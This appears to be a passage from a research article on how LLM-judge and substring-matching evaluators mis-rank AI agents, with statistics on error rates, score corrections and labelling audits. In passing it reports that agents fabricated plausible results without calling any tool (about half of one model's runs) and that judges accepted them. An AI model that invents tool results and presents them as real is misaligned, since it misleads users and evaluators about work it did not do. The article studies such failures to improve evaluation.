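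The gaps between models on many leaderboards are already small. Huang (2026), in *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, compared the ten highest-scoring entries on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, giving each code repository equal weight. In 39 of the 45 pairs, the gap was either smaller than 2 points or too uncertain to tell which entry was better. A judge with a J of 0.1 would shrink gaps like these to a tenth of their size.

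### Unequal error rates

The worst model, C, comes first in the last column. The judge accepts 70% of C's right answers and 75% of its wrong ones, so C's score is 0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 75% = 73%.

A much smaller change would have been enough. Raising the FPR for C by d adds (1 − p(C)) × d to C's score, and C overtakes A when this exceeds the measured gap between them:

(1 − p(C)) × d > J × (p(A) − p(C))

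Here the condition is 0.6 × d > 0.04, so C overtakes A once its FPR is 7 points higher than A's. With a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 5%, J would be 0.9, and C's FPR would have to be more than 60 points higher. A weak judge therefore gives reliable rankings only if its error rates are almost the same for every model.

The judge's false positive rate (FPR) can easily differ between models, because some models restate the question more often than others, or respond to a failed tool call with a plausible guess rather than an error message. A weak model also has more wrong answers than a strong one, so the same rise in FPR increases its score more.

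Adding tasks makes this reversal more likely. On 300 tasks per model, C would outscore A about 91% of the time, and on 3,000 tasks it would almost always do so. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) found a similar limit in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, which studied how harnesses affect model rankings on nine agent benchmarks. Some models do better in one harness than in another, and the advantage doesn't average out over tasks. They estimated each ranking's reliability on a scale from 0 to 1. Even infinitely many similar tasks would have raised it by at most 0.10, and on one web benchmark only from 0.148 to 0.153. They didn't study judges, but a judge's bias toward one model doesn't average out over tasks either.

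### Seven models, two rankings

Gurram scored the same runs from seven models with both the substring judge and the structured validator. None of the runs had corrupted arguments. The numbers in brackets are ranks.

| Model | Runs | Validator | Substring judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 35 | 77.1% (1) | 54.3% (6) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 306 | 69.3% (2) | 71.2% (2) |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 306 | 66.3% (3) | 74.2% (1) |
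| GPT-4.1-nano | 306 | 56.5% (4) | 60.8% (5) |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 306 | 47.1% (5) | 68.3% (3) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 306 | 32.7% (6) | 52.6% (7) |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 306 | 5.6% (7) | 63.4% (4) |

The validator's scores range from 5.6% to 77.1%, while the substring judge's range only from 52.6% to 74.2%. The two also rank the models differently. Kendall's tau (τ), a measure of how well two rankings agree, is the number of pairs they put in the same order minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Identical rankings give 1, fully reversed ones give −1, and unrelated ones average 0. The seven models make 21 pairs, of which the validator and the substring judge put 12 in the same order and 9 in opposite orders, so τ is 3/21, or 0.14. A random ordering would give a τ at least this high 39% of the time.

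This figure depends heavily on o3-mini, which has only 35 runs and accounts for five of the nine reversed pairs. Without it, 11 of the remaining 15 pairs are in the same order and τ rises to 0.47. A random ordering of six models would reach that value 14% of the time. One of the four remaining reversals is between DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1-mini, which the validator barely separates. The substring judge may carry some information about the order of these models, but seven models are too few to tell how much.

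The substring judge's failure is clearest for Gemini-2.0-Flash. According to the validator, the model completed 17 of its 306 tasks (5.6%), but the judge accepted 194 of its answers. The judge therefore accepted at least 177 of the 289 wrong answers, or 61%. The validator also requires the agent to call the right tools, but checking only the values and claims in the answers would have raised the model's score to just 7.5%.

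The judge's error rates differed between models. GPT-4o-mini succeeded almost six times as often as Gemini-2.0-Flash, but the substring judge scored it 10.8 points lower. If the error rates had been equal and J positive, GPT-4o-mini would have scored higher. Sampling noise is an unlikely explanation because the gap is about 2.7 standard errors. A negative J shared by all the models could also reverse this pair, but then DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1-mini wouldn't have had the two highest substring scores.

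The two models failed in different ways. The validator classified 51.0% of Gemini-2.0-Flash's runs as fabricated, compared with 12.1% of GPT-4o-mini's. Gemini-2.0-Flash's fabrications occurred largely because the harness accepted answers written before any tool had run. Invented results tend to pass a keyword rule more easily than refusals or incomplete runs, so the rule probably accepted more of Gemini-2.0-Flash's failures than of GPT-4o-mini's.

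LLM judges also disagree with each other about rankings, though usually less than this. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged the same models on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of chat prompts. Their rankings had a τ of 0.64, so about 8 of 45 model pairs were in opposite orders. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 in place of Sonnet 4.5, τ was 0.42, or about 13 pairs. Most of the disagreements were in the middle of the leaderboard, among models with similar scores. Gurram's substring judge, by contrast, ranked a model that almost never succeeded above three that succeeded on 33% to 77% of tasks.

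### The experiment with the wrong sign

The score equation also applies when researchers use judges to compare two conditions for the same model. The table gives the error rates in Gurram's 1,085 pairs of normal and corrupted runs and includes the majority vote of three LLM judges for comparison.

| Judge | Normal runs | Corrupted runs | Change in points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
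| Structured validator | 52.4% | 74.5% | +22.0 (18.4 to 25.5) |
| Vote of three LLM judges | 67.2% | 69.7% | +2.5 (−0.2 to 5.6) |
| Substring judge | 35.0% | 31.8% | −3.2 (−6.0 to −0.4) |

The substring judge scored agents as slightly more accurate when they were given the wrong city or patient. The validator marked only the corrupted run wrong in 286 pairs and only the normal run wrong in 47, while the substring judge did so in 76 and 111 pairs, respectively. Some of these differences reflect ordinary variation, since two identical runs of GPT-4o-mini differ in about 15% of their labels.

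The judge missed the damage because an answer about the wrong city still contains reference words. But a judge with a J of zero and constant error rates would have measured no change, so the fall of 3.2 points needs a further explanation, unless it is mostly noise.

A change in FPR alone would be enough to explain the measured scores. If the judge accepted 70% of right answers in both conditions, the scores imply that it accepted 60% of wrong answers in normal runs and 68% in corrupted runs. This is plausible because many wrong answers in normal runs follow a failed tool call and may mention the failure, while a corrupted call usually leads to a fluent answer on the right topic. Gurram didn't publish the judge's TPR and FPR for each condition, so this is only a possible explanation.

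The LLM judges' vote showed the effect in the right direction but at only about a ninth of its size, much as a judge with a J of 0.11 would. Its accuracy varied by model. For DeepSeek-V3, the vote showed the error rate falling by 6.3 points, while the validator showed it rising by 32.6.

Even with an accurate judge, ranking models by robustness from this experiment can be misleading. Measured by the validator, the corruption raised the error rates of five of the seven models by 25 to 36 points. Gemini-2.0-Flash would rank as the most robust because its error rate rose by only 0.6 points, but it failed about 95% of the tasks in both conditions and ran no tool in 165 of its 175 corrupted runs, so there was rarely a call to corrupt.

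### Poor verdicts, good rankings

A judge can also be poor on single answers and still rank models well. The best evidence on substring matching comes from Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024). *Judging the Judges* compared human verdicts with those of several automatic judges on nine models' answers to 400 questions from the TriviaQA benchmark. One judge, called "contains", accepts an answer if any listed reference answer occurs in it, ignoring capitalization.

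"Contains" agreed only moderately with people on individual answers, with a Scott's pi (a chance-corrected coefficient similar to kappa) of 0.64. Yet its ranking of the models had a Spearman correlation of 0.99 with the human ranking (1 means identical order), the highest of any judge in the study. The table gives these scores and those of an exact-match rule.

| Model | People | Contains | Exact match |
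|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 91.50% | 70.00% | 58.25% |
| Llama-2 70B base | 83.75% | 68.00% | 63.75% |
| Llama-2 13B base | 72.75% | 60.00% | 56.00% |
| Llama-2 70B chat | 72.25% | 59.50% | 36.25% |
| Mistral 7B base | 71.75% | 57.25% | 59.50% |
| Llama-2 7B base | 62.50% | 50.75% | 46.75% |
| Mistral 7B instruct | 60.75% | 44.00% | 20.25% |
| Llama-2 13B chat | 56.50% | 46.25% | 0.25% |
| Llama-2 7B chat | 56.00% | 39.00% | 24.00% |

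"Contains" underestimated all nine models by 10 to 22 points, but it put 35 of the 36 pairs of models in the same order as people did. Thakur and colleagues compare such a judge to a strict teacher who marks everyone down. An LLM judge, Llama-3 70B, agreed with people much better on individual answers, with a Scott's pi of 0.88, but its rank correlation of 0.93 was slightly lower than that of "contains" because it reversed two pairs instead of one.

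The score equation explains why the ranking was preserved. If a judge's error rates are the same for every model, plotting its scores against the human scores gives a straight line with slope J. The best-fitting line for "contains" has a slope of about 0.85, and all nine models lie within 4.5 points of it. For Gurram's substring judge, the best-fitting line without o3-mini has a slope of about 0.18, and GPT-4o-mini lies 10 points from it.

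Several features of the trivia study helped the judge rank models correctly. The references contained the answers, often in several spellings, so a wrong answer rarely matched. Thakur and colleagues told the chat models to reply in a few words and showed every model five examples, which made the answers similar in form. The models' true scores were up to 35 points apart, so the judge could rank most pairs correctly despite modest differences in its error rates across models.

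Exact match was applied to the same questions, answers and references, but its rank correlation was only 0.67. It gave Llama-2 13B chat a score of 0.25%, although people accepted 56.50% of that model's answers, and it gave the base version 56.00%. Its true positive rate was therefore below 1% for the chat version and may have been as high as 77% for the base version. The chat version probably scored lower because it added words around its answers.

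In Gurram's data, too, large judge errors had little effect on the ranking. When Gurram replaced the validator's gold values with the often incorrect ones in the task files, overall accuracy fell from 46.8% to 27.5%. But the τ between the old and new rankings was 0.90, so only one of the 21 pairs of models changed places. A wrong gold value makes a task harder to pass for any model that follows the question, which keeps the judge's errors similar across models.

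*KnowVis* (2026) found similar evidence for image generators. When it corrected an automatic judge's errors on 50 images from five models, no model moved more than one place in the ranking. The paper warns against generalizing from so small a sample.

In all these cases, the judge's errors affected the models to a similar degree. Collot and colleagues simulated 100,000 comparisons under this condition. In each, three judges with random error rates scored the same five models, and each judge's error rates were the same for all five. Choosing the judge with the highest J on a labelled sample found the one that ranked the models best 75.2% of the time, compared with 67.5% when choosing by ordinary accuracy. J is therefore a useful guide to how well a judge will rank models, provided that the judge's error rates don't depend on the model.

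### A change of winner on AgentRewardBench

Data on web agents show that even a fairly good judge can rank a different agent first than human experts do. Huang reanalysed 1,302 runs by four agents from AgentRewardBench, comparing the experts' labels with the official rule-based checks and with the verdicts of an LLM judge, GPT-4o-mini.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranked first under the experts' labels, and GPT-4o ranked first under GPT-4o-mini's. The official checks missed 42.3% of the runs the experts counted as successes and understated the overall success rate by 8.6 percentage points. GPT-4o-mini accepted 18.0% of the failures and overstated the success rate by 7.9 points. With the experts' success rate of 27.8%, these figures imply a Youden's J of about 0.53 for the official checks and 0.64 for GPT-4o-mini. Each method reversed the experts' ordering of one of the six pairs of agents.

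The change of winner involved two agents that were almost tied. By the experts' labels, Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded in 33.9% of its runs and GPT-4o in 32.8%. A J of 0.64 would shrink that gap to 0.7 points, so a very small difference between the two agents' error rates would reverse it. Huang doesn't name the pair that the official checks reversed, but it is presumably GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL, which are in the opposite order in the benchmark's own study. Those two were 9 points apart by the experts' labels, so the official checks' error rates must have differed considerably between them.

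The mix of tasks affected the ranking less than the source of the labels did. One agent had no runs on VisualWebArena, so Huang left that benchmark out and gave the other three groups of tasks equal weight. All four agents' scores fell, by up to 5.1 points, but their ranking under the experts' labels stayed the same.

### Correcting the scores

If we know a judge's error rates, we can solve the score equation for the true success rate:

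p = (q − FPR) / J

Statisticians call this formula the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after Rogan and Gladen's 1978 paper on screening tests for disease. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) adapted it to LLM judges. Researchers estimate TPR and FPR from a sample of answers with human labels, then apply the formula to the judge's score on the whole benchmark. With a TPR of 70% and an FPR of 60%, model A's measured 68% becomes (0.68 − 0.60)/0.10, or 80%, which is its true rate.

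Dividing by J also magnifies every error in q. When J is 0.1, a measured score that is 2 points too high makes the corrected score 20 points too high. On 300 tasks, model A's measured score would have a standard error of 2.7 points, and its corrected score would have one of 27 points. The corrected score also depends on the FPR, which has a standard error of about 5 points when estimated from 100 wrong answers. If the estimate were 65% instead of 60%, J would appear to be 0.05 and model A's corrected score would fall from 80% to 60%.

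At J = 0, the formula divides by zero, and no other formula can recover p from q because the judge gives every model the same expected score. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) therefore assumes that J isn't zero when it derives the estimator's statistical properties, and *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) requires TPR to exceed FPR. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of agents that handle transactions, describes a batch on which an LLM judge reported a failure rate of 0%. The paper concludes that nobody could have put a limit on the true rate without human labels.

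Gurram's substring judge has a J too close to zero for the formula to help. Its κ against the human labels is near zero, and its scores for the seven models span 21.6 points. If J were 0.1 for every model, the true success rates would have to span 216 points, but they can't span more than 100.

Even when the formula works, using the same error rates for every model can't change the ranking, because the correction subtracts the same number from each score and divides by the same positive J. The correction also doesn't make close models easier to separate, because the gap and its sampling error grow by the same factor. In the reversal example, the shared rates would give model C a corrected score of (0.73 − 0.60)/0.10, or 130%. Only C's own rates, a TPR of 70% and an FPR of 75%, give the right answer of 40%.

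Estimating separate rates requires human labels for every model, which is expensive. Huang tested whether labels for some agents can help correct another agent's scores. Huang fitted a model on three of the four AgentRewardBench agents to predict the experts' labels from the automatic verdicts, then tested it on the fourth. The predictions were closer to the experts' labels than the raw verdicts were, for every agent and for both the official checks and GPT-4o-mini. But the test covered predictions for single runs, not rankings, and both judges had a J above 0.5.

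Fiedler found that sharing error rates between models can make a comparison worse. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered multiple-choice questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. An LLM judge, Mistral Large, read each model's reasoning without the final answer and decided whether it led to the correct choice. Fiedler could check every estimate against the answer key. On the biology questions, Gemma 3 was right 76.6% of the time and Qwen 2.5 71.8%.

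| Method | Gemma 3's estimated lead (points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key | +4.8 | |
| Raw judge scores | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Correction with Qwen 2.5's error rates for both | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Correction with each model's own error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++ | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The judge accepted 98.8% of Qwen 2.5's correct answers but only 74.6% of Gemma 3's, and J was 0.38 for Qwen 2.5 and 0.09 for Gemma 3, so the raw scores put the wrong model ahead. Correcting both scores with Qwen 2.5's error rates made the mistake larger, and the confidence interval still excluded the true value. Correcting each model with its own error rates removed most of the bias, but dividing by Gemma 3's J of 0.09 made the interval too wide to be useful.

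A comparison of raw judge scores can also be right by luck. On the law questions, the same judge scored the two models at 72.3% and 69.8%, when their true rates were 33.4% and 30.8%. Its errors happened to raise both scores by about 39 points, so the measured gap of 2.5 points was close to the true gap of 2.6. The judge's J was 0.14 for one model and 0.18 for the other. If its error rates had been the same for both models, with J in that range, the gap would have shrunk to less than half a point.

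PPI++, the last method in the table, avoids dividing by J. It starts from the share of right answers in a human-labelled sample of the model's own output. It then adjusts this share according to how much the judge's score on the full benchmark differs from its score on the sample:

estimate = human score on sample + λ × (judge's score on benchmark − judge's score on sample)

PPI++ chooses the weight λ to make the estimate as precise as possible. As J approaches zero, so does λ, and the estimate becomes the human score on the sample. With a judge at chance level, the estimate's precision therefore depends entirely on how many answers people have labelled for each model. PPI++ was the most reliable method overall in Fiedler's tests, although on biology it overstated Gemma 3's lead by 10 points.

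## Where substring matching works and how to test it

A substring rule can agree well with people when the reference contains the answer. In *Replacing Judges with Juries*, Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) had language models retrieve documents and answer questions from three datasets, then compared several judges with human annotators. Their string rule accepted an answer if, after normalization, it contained a reference answer. Its κ with the annotators was 0.827 on TriviaQA, 0.662 on HotpotQA and 0.651 on Natural Questions. GPT-4 as a judge scored slightly lower on Natural Questions (0.627) but higher on the other two.

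These figures somewhat favor the rule because the annotators judged whether an answer contained the meaning of the reference, so a mistake in the reference would have caused both to err. Even so, the values are far above the −0.011 that Gurram measured. The questions had short factual answers, which the references stated.

### Four conditions

A text match is most reliable when a task meets four conditions:

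1. The reference contains the gold value.
2. The value is short, and the query doesn't contain it.
3. The task fixes the format of the answer.
4. A wrong answer is unlikely to contain the value.

The rule can only check an output if the reference contains the gold value, and that value must be correct. Gurram traced many of the wrong gold values in the task files to the program that generated the tasks. It drew one random value for the question and another for the answer key instead of reusing the first. The most common conflicts were over which product the user wanted (96 tasks) and how many days a forecast should cover (91 tasks).

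Substring matching suits short values such as order numbers, which can be written in only a few ways, whereas agents rarely reproduce a whole sentence from a reference. If the query doesn't contain the value, an agent can't pass by repeating the question.

A fixed format prevents mismatches between equivalent answers. Verga and colleagues found that, without a fixed format, their string rule unfairly penalized Cohere's Command models, which tended to write dates in the British or Canadian style while the references used the American style.

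The ideal value to match is short but distinctive. A single digit can easily appear in a wrong answer by accident, but a particular six-digit number has only about a 0.0015% chance of appearing among 20 random digits.

The table compares a task that meets all four conditions with one that meets none. In the first task, a user writes, "Find the tracking number for order 5512 and reply with the number only." The second is the Mumbai weather task.

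| Condition | Tracking number | Weather in Mumbai |
|---|---|---|
| Gold value in the reference | "TRK-7Q4M-2208" | "Weather analysis for Mumbai" gives no weather |
| Short and absent from the query | 13 characters that the agent has to look up | "Weather" and "Mumbai" are both in the query |
| Fixed format | The number only | Any number of sentences |
| Unlikely in a wrong answer | Almost impossible to guess | Most wrong answers mention Mumbai or the weather |

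A match on the tracking number is also indirect evidence that the agent used the tool, because the agent could hardly have produced those 13 characters otherwise. A match on "27 °C" is weaker evidence, since an agent could guess a plausible temperature. Since the tracking task requires the answer to contain only the number, the benchmark could also use exact match, which would fail an agent that listed every tracking number on the account.

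Many tasks meet only some of the conditions. If a user asks whether a product is in stock and wants a one-word reply, a rule can tell "yes" from "no", but an agent that never checks the stock will be right about half the time. If a user asks which of two products is cheaper, the query names both, so an agent can pass a containment rule by repeating both names.

### Evidence from refusal detection

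To measure how often a model declines requests, researchers often search its responses for phrases such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry". This is a simpler matching task because they can use one list of phrases for every request instead of a separate reference for each task.

A substring list can miss many refusals even when most of the responses it flags are refusals. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (Quan, Hao et al., 2026) presents a benchmark of requests to design toxins and compares a list of 31 substrings with human labels on 200 responses. The list's precision, the share of flagged responses that were refusals, was 93.0%. But it missed 41 of the 94 refusals, so its recall, or TPR, was only 56.4%. Its κ was 0.54, compared with 0.81 between human annotators.

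Another audit seems to give a much better result. Du and Hu (2026), in *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, studied whether models decline unanswerable questions, such as a division by zero. They searched for words such as "cannot" and "undefined". Their audit of 4,500 records found 4 false detections among the 751 records the search had flagged, a precision of 99.5%.

This figure does not measure recall, because the audit had no labels for refusals that the detector missed. If the detector had the same 56.4% recall as the list of 31 substrings, it would have missed about 580 refusals, and the audit would still have found 4 errors.

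The labels are also uncertain. A language model helped assign them, and one author reviewed only the cases marked as uncertain. In later experiments, Du and Hu added a second review, also assisted by a language model. This review found that the original labels were too generous in 10 of 37 provisional cases of changed behavior on one model's coding questions. Du and Hu have since replaced the keyword detector.

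The precision of substring matching depends on the phrase's position in the response and on the model that wrote it. In *Refusal Is Not Scored*, a 2026 study of bias evaluation, a reviewer checked 67 responses flagged as refusals and confirmed 63. All 54 responses that began with a listed phrase were refusals, but 4 of the 13 with the phrase further in were ordinary answers. All the confirmed refusals came from Llama 3.1. Gemma 3 and Mistral each had one flagged response, and neither was a refusal.

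*When the Defense Writes the Refusal* (2026) found far more false alarms with defenses meant to stop models from answering harmful requests. A keyword list flagged 7,532 of 28,000 responses to harmless requests as refusals, but the study estimates that only about 138 were. Most of the excess came from defenses that wrapped the output in a written rationale. The list also missed 27 of 31 refusals that came directly from the system, so its count wasn't a reliable upper limit on refusals.

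None of these results shows how well a substring judge measures task correctness. A refusal is visible in the response itself, often in stock phrases. Whether "27 °C" is correct depends on what the weather tool returned, and a wrong temperature can be reported in the same words as a right one. So even perfect precision in detecting refusals would not be evidence that the Mumbai judge works, and a recall of 56.4% for refusals doesn't mean that a search for tracking numbers would miss nearly half of the right answers.

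### Three tests without human labels

Before anyone labels an answer, three inexpensive tests can show that a judge is too lenient.

The simplest test is to submit the text of each query as the answer. A judge that accepts "What is the weather in Mumbai?" as an answer to that question gives credit for repetition. For requests such as "Schedule the Budget review for three o'clock", a high acceptance rate is unavoidable, so the benchmark also needs to check the calendar.

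The next test is to run an agent that makes no tool calls and returns an empty answer. This can expose empty references and tasks that an agent can pass by leaving the database unchanged. The do-nothing agent's pass rate is also a baseline for real agents. *Auditing the Audit* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) treats a model's score as evidence only if it exceeds a trivial baseline by at least two standard errors. On τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, where the do-nothing agent passed 38%, Claude Opus 4.1's 54% just meets this standard, while GPT-5's 30% does not.

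The last test pairs real answers with references from other tasks. If the judge accepts these mismatched pairs about as often as correctly matched ones, its verdicts depend very little on the task. The pairs should come from similar tasks, such as weather questions about different cities, because even a poor rule will usually reject a weather answer to a calendar task. The test should exclude pairs whose tasks share a gold value, since the answer may be right for both.

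The table shows the test results for four combinations of rule and reference for the Mumbai task. The mismatched answer is "The weather in Delhi is 31 °C."

| Rule and reference | Query as answer | Empty answer | Mismatched answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any keyword from "Weather analysis for Mumbai" | Accept | Reject | Accept |
| Both "weather" and "Mumbai" | Accept | Reject | Reject |
| Whole reference, but the reference is empty | Accept | Accept | Accept |
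| Whole reference, "27 °C" | Reject | Reject | Reject |

One test isn't enough to check a matching rule. The rule that requires both "weather" and "Mumbai" correctly rejects the answer about Delhi, but it would accept any temperature for Mumbai. Submitting the query as the answer exposes this weakness.

A judge that rejected every answer would pass all three tests, so checking whether a judge accepts right answers requires human labels.

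### Labelling accepted and rejected answers

The labelled sample needs both answers the judge accepted and answers it rejected, so that you can estimate how many wrong answers it accepted and how many right ones it missed.

A simple random sample includes both outputs the judge flagged and outputs it didn't. For *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt* (2026), a study of simulated governments run by AI agents, annotators labelled 200 segments chosen at random, regardless of the judge's verdict. The judge's precision was 82% and its recall 74%, so it probably undercounted corruption slightly. Labelling only the flagged segments would have measured its precision but not its recall.

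Random samples are poor tests of a judge when one class is rare. For *PowerBench* (2026), a benchmark of requests that could shift power between people or groups, annotators checked 60 responses and marked 6 as harmful. The judge marked none, so agreement was 90% and κ was 0. With only 6 harmful responses, the 95% confidence interval for the share of harmful responses the judge detects runs from 0% to 46%.

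This example also shows why a study should report TPR and FPR along with κ. A κ of 0 doesn't show that the judge in *PowerBench* never flagged a response, but its TPR and FPR do, since both are 0% if flagging is the positive verdict.

Researchers can get more examples of the rarer verdict by sampling a fixed number of accepted and rejected answers. They must then reweight the results, because the sample no longer reflects how often the judge accepts answers. *CUA-Universe* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used this method for a vision-language model that judged agents operating desktop software, but it works equally well for a string rule. For each of 16 applications, three annotators labelled 30 runs that the judge had accepted and 30 that it had rejected, without seeing its scores.

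The annotators confirmed 475 of the 480 accepted runs as full successes. They also found 25 full successes among the 480 rejected runs. Let a be the share of all runs that the judge accepts, v the share of accepted runs that people call right, and w the share of rejected runs that people call right. Then

TPR = av / [av + (1 − a)w]

FPR = a(1 − v) / [a(1 − v) + (1 − a)(1 − w)]

Here v is 475/480, or 99.0%, and w is 25/480, or 5.2%. Shi and colleagues weighted each application by its own acceptance rate and reported 97.0% agreement and a κ of 0.94. The agreement figure implies an overall acceptance rate of about 53%. The table shows the results the same labels would give at other acceptance rates.

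| Judge's acceptance rate | TPR | FPR | Agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 67.9% | 0.1% | 95.2% | 0.78 |
| 53% | 95.5% | 1.2% | 97.0% | 0.94 |
| 90% | 99.4% | 9.0% | 98.5% | 0.92 |

Weighting made little difference in this study because the judge accepted about half of all runs, as in the sample. At an acceptance rate of 10%, it would have rejected nearly a third of the successful runs. The 5.2% that Shi and colleagues call the false-negative rate is the share of rejected runs that succeeded, so it would be the same in every row. The share of successful runs that the judge rejected is 1 − TPR, about 4.5% at their acceptance rate.

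Skipping this step can make recall look too high. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), a study of bias in language models, tested a keyword detector for refusals on 504 responses, sampled by model, topic and whether the detector flagged them. One evaluator found no false alarms among the 168 flagged responses and 3 missed refusals among the other 336. From this evaluator's labels, the study reports a recall of 98.2% (168/171). But if the detector flagged only 5% of the full dataset and missed refusals at the same rate among unflagged responses, its recall there would be about 85%.

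*Hippo* (2026), a paper on agents that learn from past runs, reports a κ of 0.89 for a judge that looks for lucky successes among runs that WebArena's evaluator had passed. The 200 labelled runs were split evenly between those the judge had flagged and those it hadn't. *Hippo* calculates κ from the pooled counts, so it could be different across all the passed runs. The calculation also leaves out six runs on which the annotators disagreed or couldn't decide, which may have removed some of the hardest cases.

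### How many labels

The number of labels depends on how precisely κ needs to be known. Let p be the share of answers that people call right and q the share that the judge accepts. If κ is close to zero, the 95% interval for a random sample of n answers extends about this far on either side of the estimate:

1.96 × 2√[p(1 − p)q(1 − q)/n] / [p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q]

With p = 38% and q = 68%, the interval's half-width is 1.63/√n, where n is the number of labeled answers, so halving it takes four times as many labels. A sample of 100 answers gives an interval of about ±0.16, and narrowing it to ±0.10 takes about 270 labels.

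The intervals for TPR and FPR depend on how many right and wrong answers the sample contains. With 38 right answers and 62 wrong ones, a TPR of 68% has an interval of about ±15 percentage points, and an FPR of 68% has one of about ±12. With 270 labels in the same proportions, these shrink to about ±9 and ±7 points.

A sample of 100 labels can be enough to distinguish a fairly good judge from chance. On Gurram's 100 labels, the GPT-4o-mini judge had a κ of 0.54, with a 95% interval from 0.36 to 0.69. A larger sample is needed to show that a judge's κ is close to zero, or to compare two judges with similar values.

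These numbers apply to each model separately, because a judge's error rates can differ between models. Gurram's 10 to 12 labelled runs per model would give an interval of roughly ±0.5 for each. Labelling 270 runs for each of seven models would take 1,890 labels, or about 340 hours at the nearly 11 minutes a run that Vaghasiya and colleagues' reviewers took. Comparing only the two or three models that matter most for a decision would be more practical.

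### What labellers need to see

Labellers should see the trace and the gold values. Gurram's annotators saw neither, and they disagreed with the structured validator in 18 cases. In 8 of these, the agent had described a plausible result without running any tool. In another 4, it had correctly refused to create an event in an occupied slot or cancel one that didn't exist. The annotators marked these refusals wrong because the reference was written as if the action had taken place.

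Related evidence from LLM judges is mixed. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) tested whether judges could find errors in answers based on source documents. Under a lenient method of matching the judges' complaints to marked errors, the judges found 91% of the errors when they could read the documents and 65% when they couldn't. Under a stricter method based on quoted text, they did no better with the documents (92%) than without them (95%).

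Labellers also need a way to report a wrong gold value, or they may copy the error into their labels. They shouldn't see the judge's verdict, which could influence their own.

### When the audit is wrong

The programs that researchers write to test a judge can have the same faults as the judge. Li and colleagues documented such errors in their own audit of five safety benchmarks, which measured how much two language models' scores changed when they reworded the questions or altered their meaning.

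One program used a text pattern to extract each answer from the model's response. For Qwen-2.5-7B on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, it extracted 44% of the answers and counted the rest as wrong, so a perfect model that wrote in the same style would have scored 44%. Rewording the questions also changed how many answers the program could extract, so part of the apparent change in the model's accuracy came from the extraction rule.

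Li and colleagues require an extraction rule to find a valid answer in at least 95% of cases. At that level, unreadable answers can lower a score by at most 5 points, which is still more than the gap between many models. Extraction failures can also be concentrated in one model. In *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026), a rule that extracted multiple-choice letters agreed with an LLM judge on every answer from two models. All the disagreements came from GPT-5-nano, which gave unreadable answers to 10% of the questions. An audit should therefore report the share of readable answers for each model.

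An intended change may also never reach the judge. Li and colleagues changed the labels on answer options, but one scoring program built its own prompts, so the change was missing from every TruthfulQA question. If a similar bug kept the references from being swapped in the mismatched-reference test, the judge would accept the "mismatched" pairs exactly as often as the original ones and would appear useless. Saving the exact text the judge receives makes this easy to check.

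Gold values can also leak into the models' answers. In *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs*, a bug copied the stored answers into the models' responses, which reduced the number of unanimous conflicts the audit found from 134 to 12. This would have made the benchmark's answer key look much more reliable than it was.

Repairs can introduce new errors. While fixing their audit, Li and colleagues changed how they scored ToxiGen, a benchmark for detecting toxic text. The new program compared the model's probabilities for two possible answers, but it had only the probabilities of the 50 most likely next tokens (words or parts of words). On most questions, neither answer was among them, so the program returned the same default answer each time, and rewording the questions appeared to have no effect. Li and colleagues found the bug only by inspecting the raw probabilities. They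 recommend that every repair come with such an inspection and an automatic test that fails on the old code.

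## LLM judges and checks of the agent's actions

Researchers who stop using substring matching usually switch to LLM judges or to structured validators, which check the agent's actions as well as its answer.

### What an LLM judge can repair

When the reference contains the gold value, an LLM judge can handle most of the differences in form that cause a string rule to fail. It can recognize that "dispatched" means "shipped", that 3 pm is 15:00, and that "nothing was deleted" doesn't report a deletion.

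This ability helps little in the Mumbai task, because neither the answer nor the reference shows whether the agent called the weather tool or what the tool returned.

Gurram's paired runs show how misleading the verdicts can then be. The table gives the share of normal runs (those without a corrupted argument) that each judge accepted. The middle column covers the 376 pairs in which the corrupted call ran cleanly, so these models could generally use the tools. The last column covers the 351 pairs in which the agent never ran a tool.

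| Judge | Pairs with a clean corrupted call | Pairs with no tool call |
|---|---|---|
| Structured validator | 73.7% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.4% | 52.1% |
| Vote of three LLM judges | 19.9% | 39.3% |

GPT-4o-mini and the three-judge vote both accepted answers more often when the agent had not called a tool. The validator rejects all of those runs because every task it scores requires a tool call. The runs with and without tool calls also contain different models and tasks, which may explain part of the difference, but a judge that could recognize right answers would have accepted answers far more often from the runs with tool calls.

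### How much the prompt matters

Gurram also ran four OpenAI models as judges with different prompts, which gave 17 configurations. Their κ with the human labels ranged from 0.21 to 0.72 and averaged 0.49. Changing only the prompt moved a model's κ by 0.23 to 0.39. A claim that "LLM judges agree moderately with people" is therefore of little use unless it specifies the prompt.

The κ of 0.72 is probably too high to expect on new data, because Gurram wrote that prompt after looking at the labelled runs. Also, if the adjudication described earlier was right, at least 16 of the 100 labels are wrong, so even a perfect judge's κ could be no higher than about 0.68. A judge that reaches 0.72 would then have to be repeating some of the annotators' mistakes.

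Neither a larger model nor a majority vote solved the problem. Among the three original judges, GPT-4o had the lowest κ (0.27) and the smaller GPT-4o-mini had the highest (0.54). A majority vote of the three reached 0.41. Voting removes errors that judges make independently, but all three used the same uninformative references.

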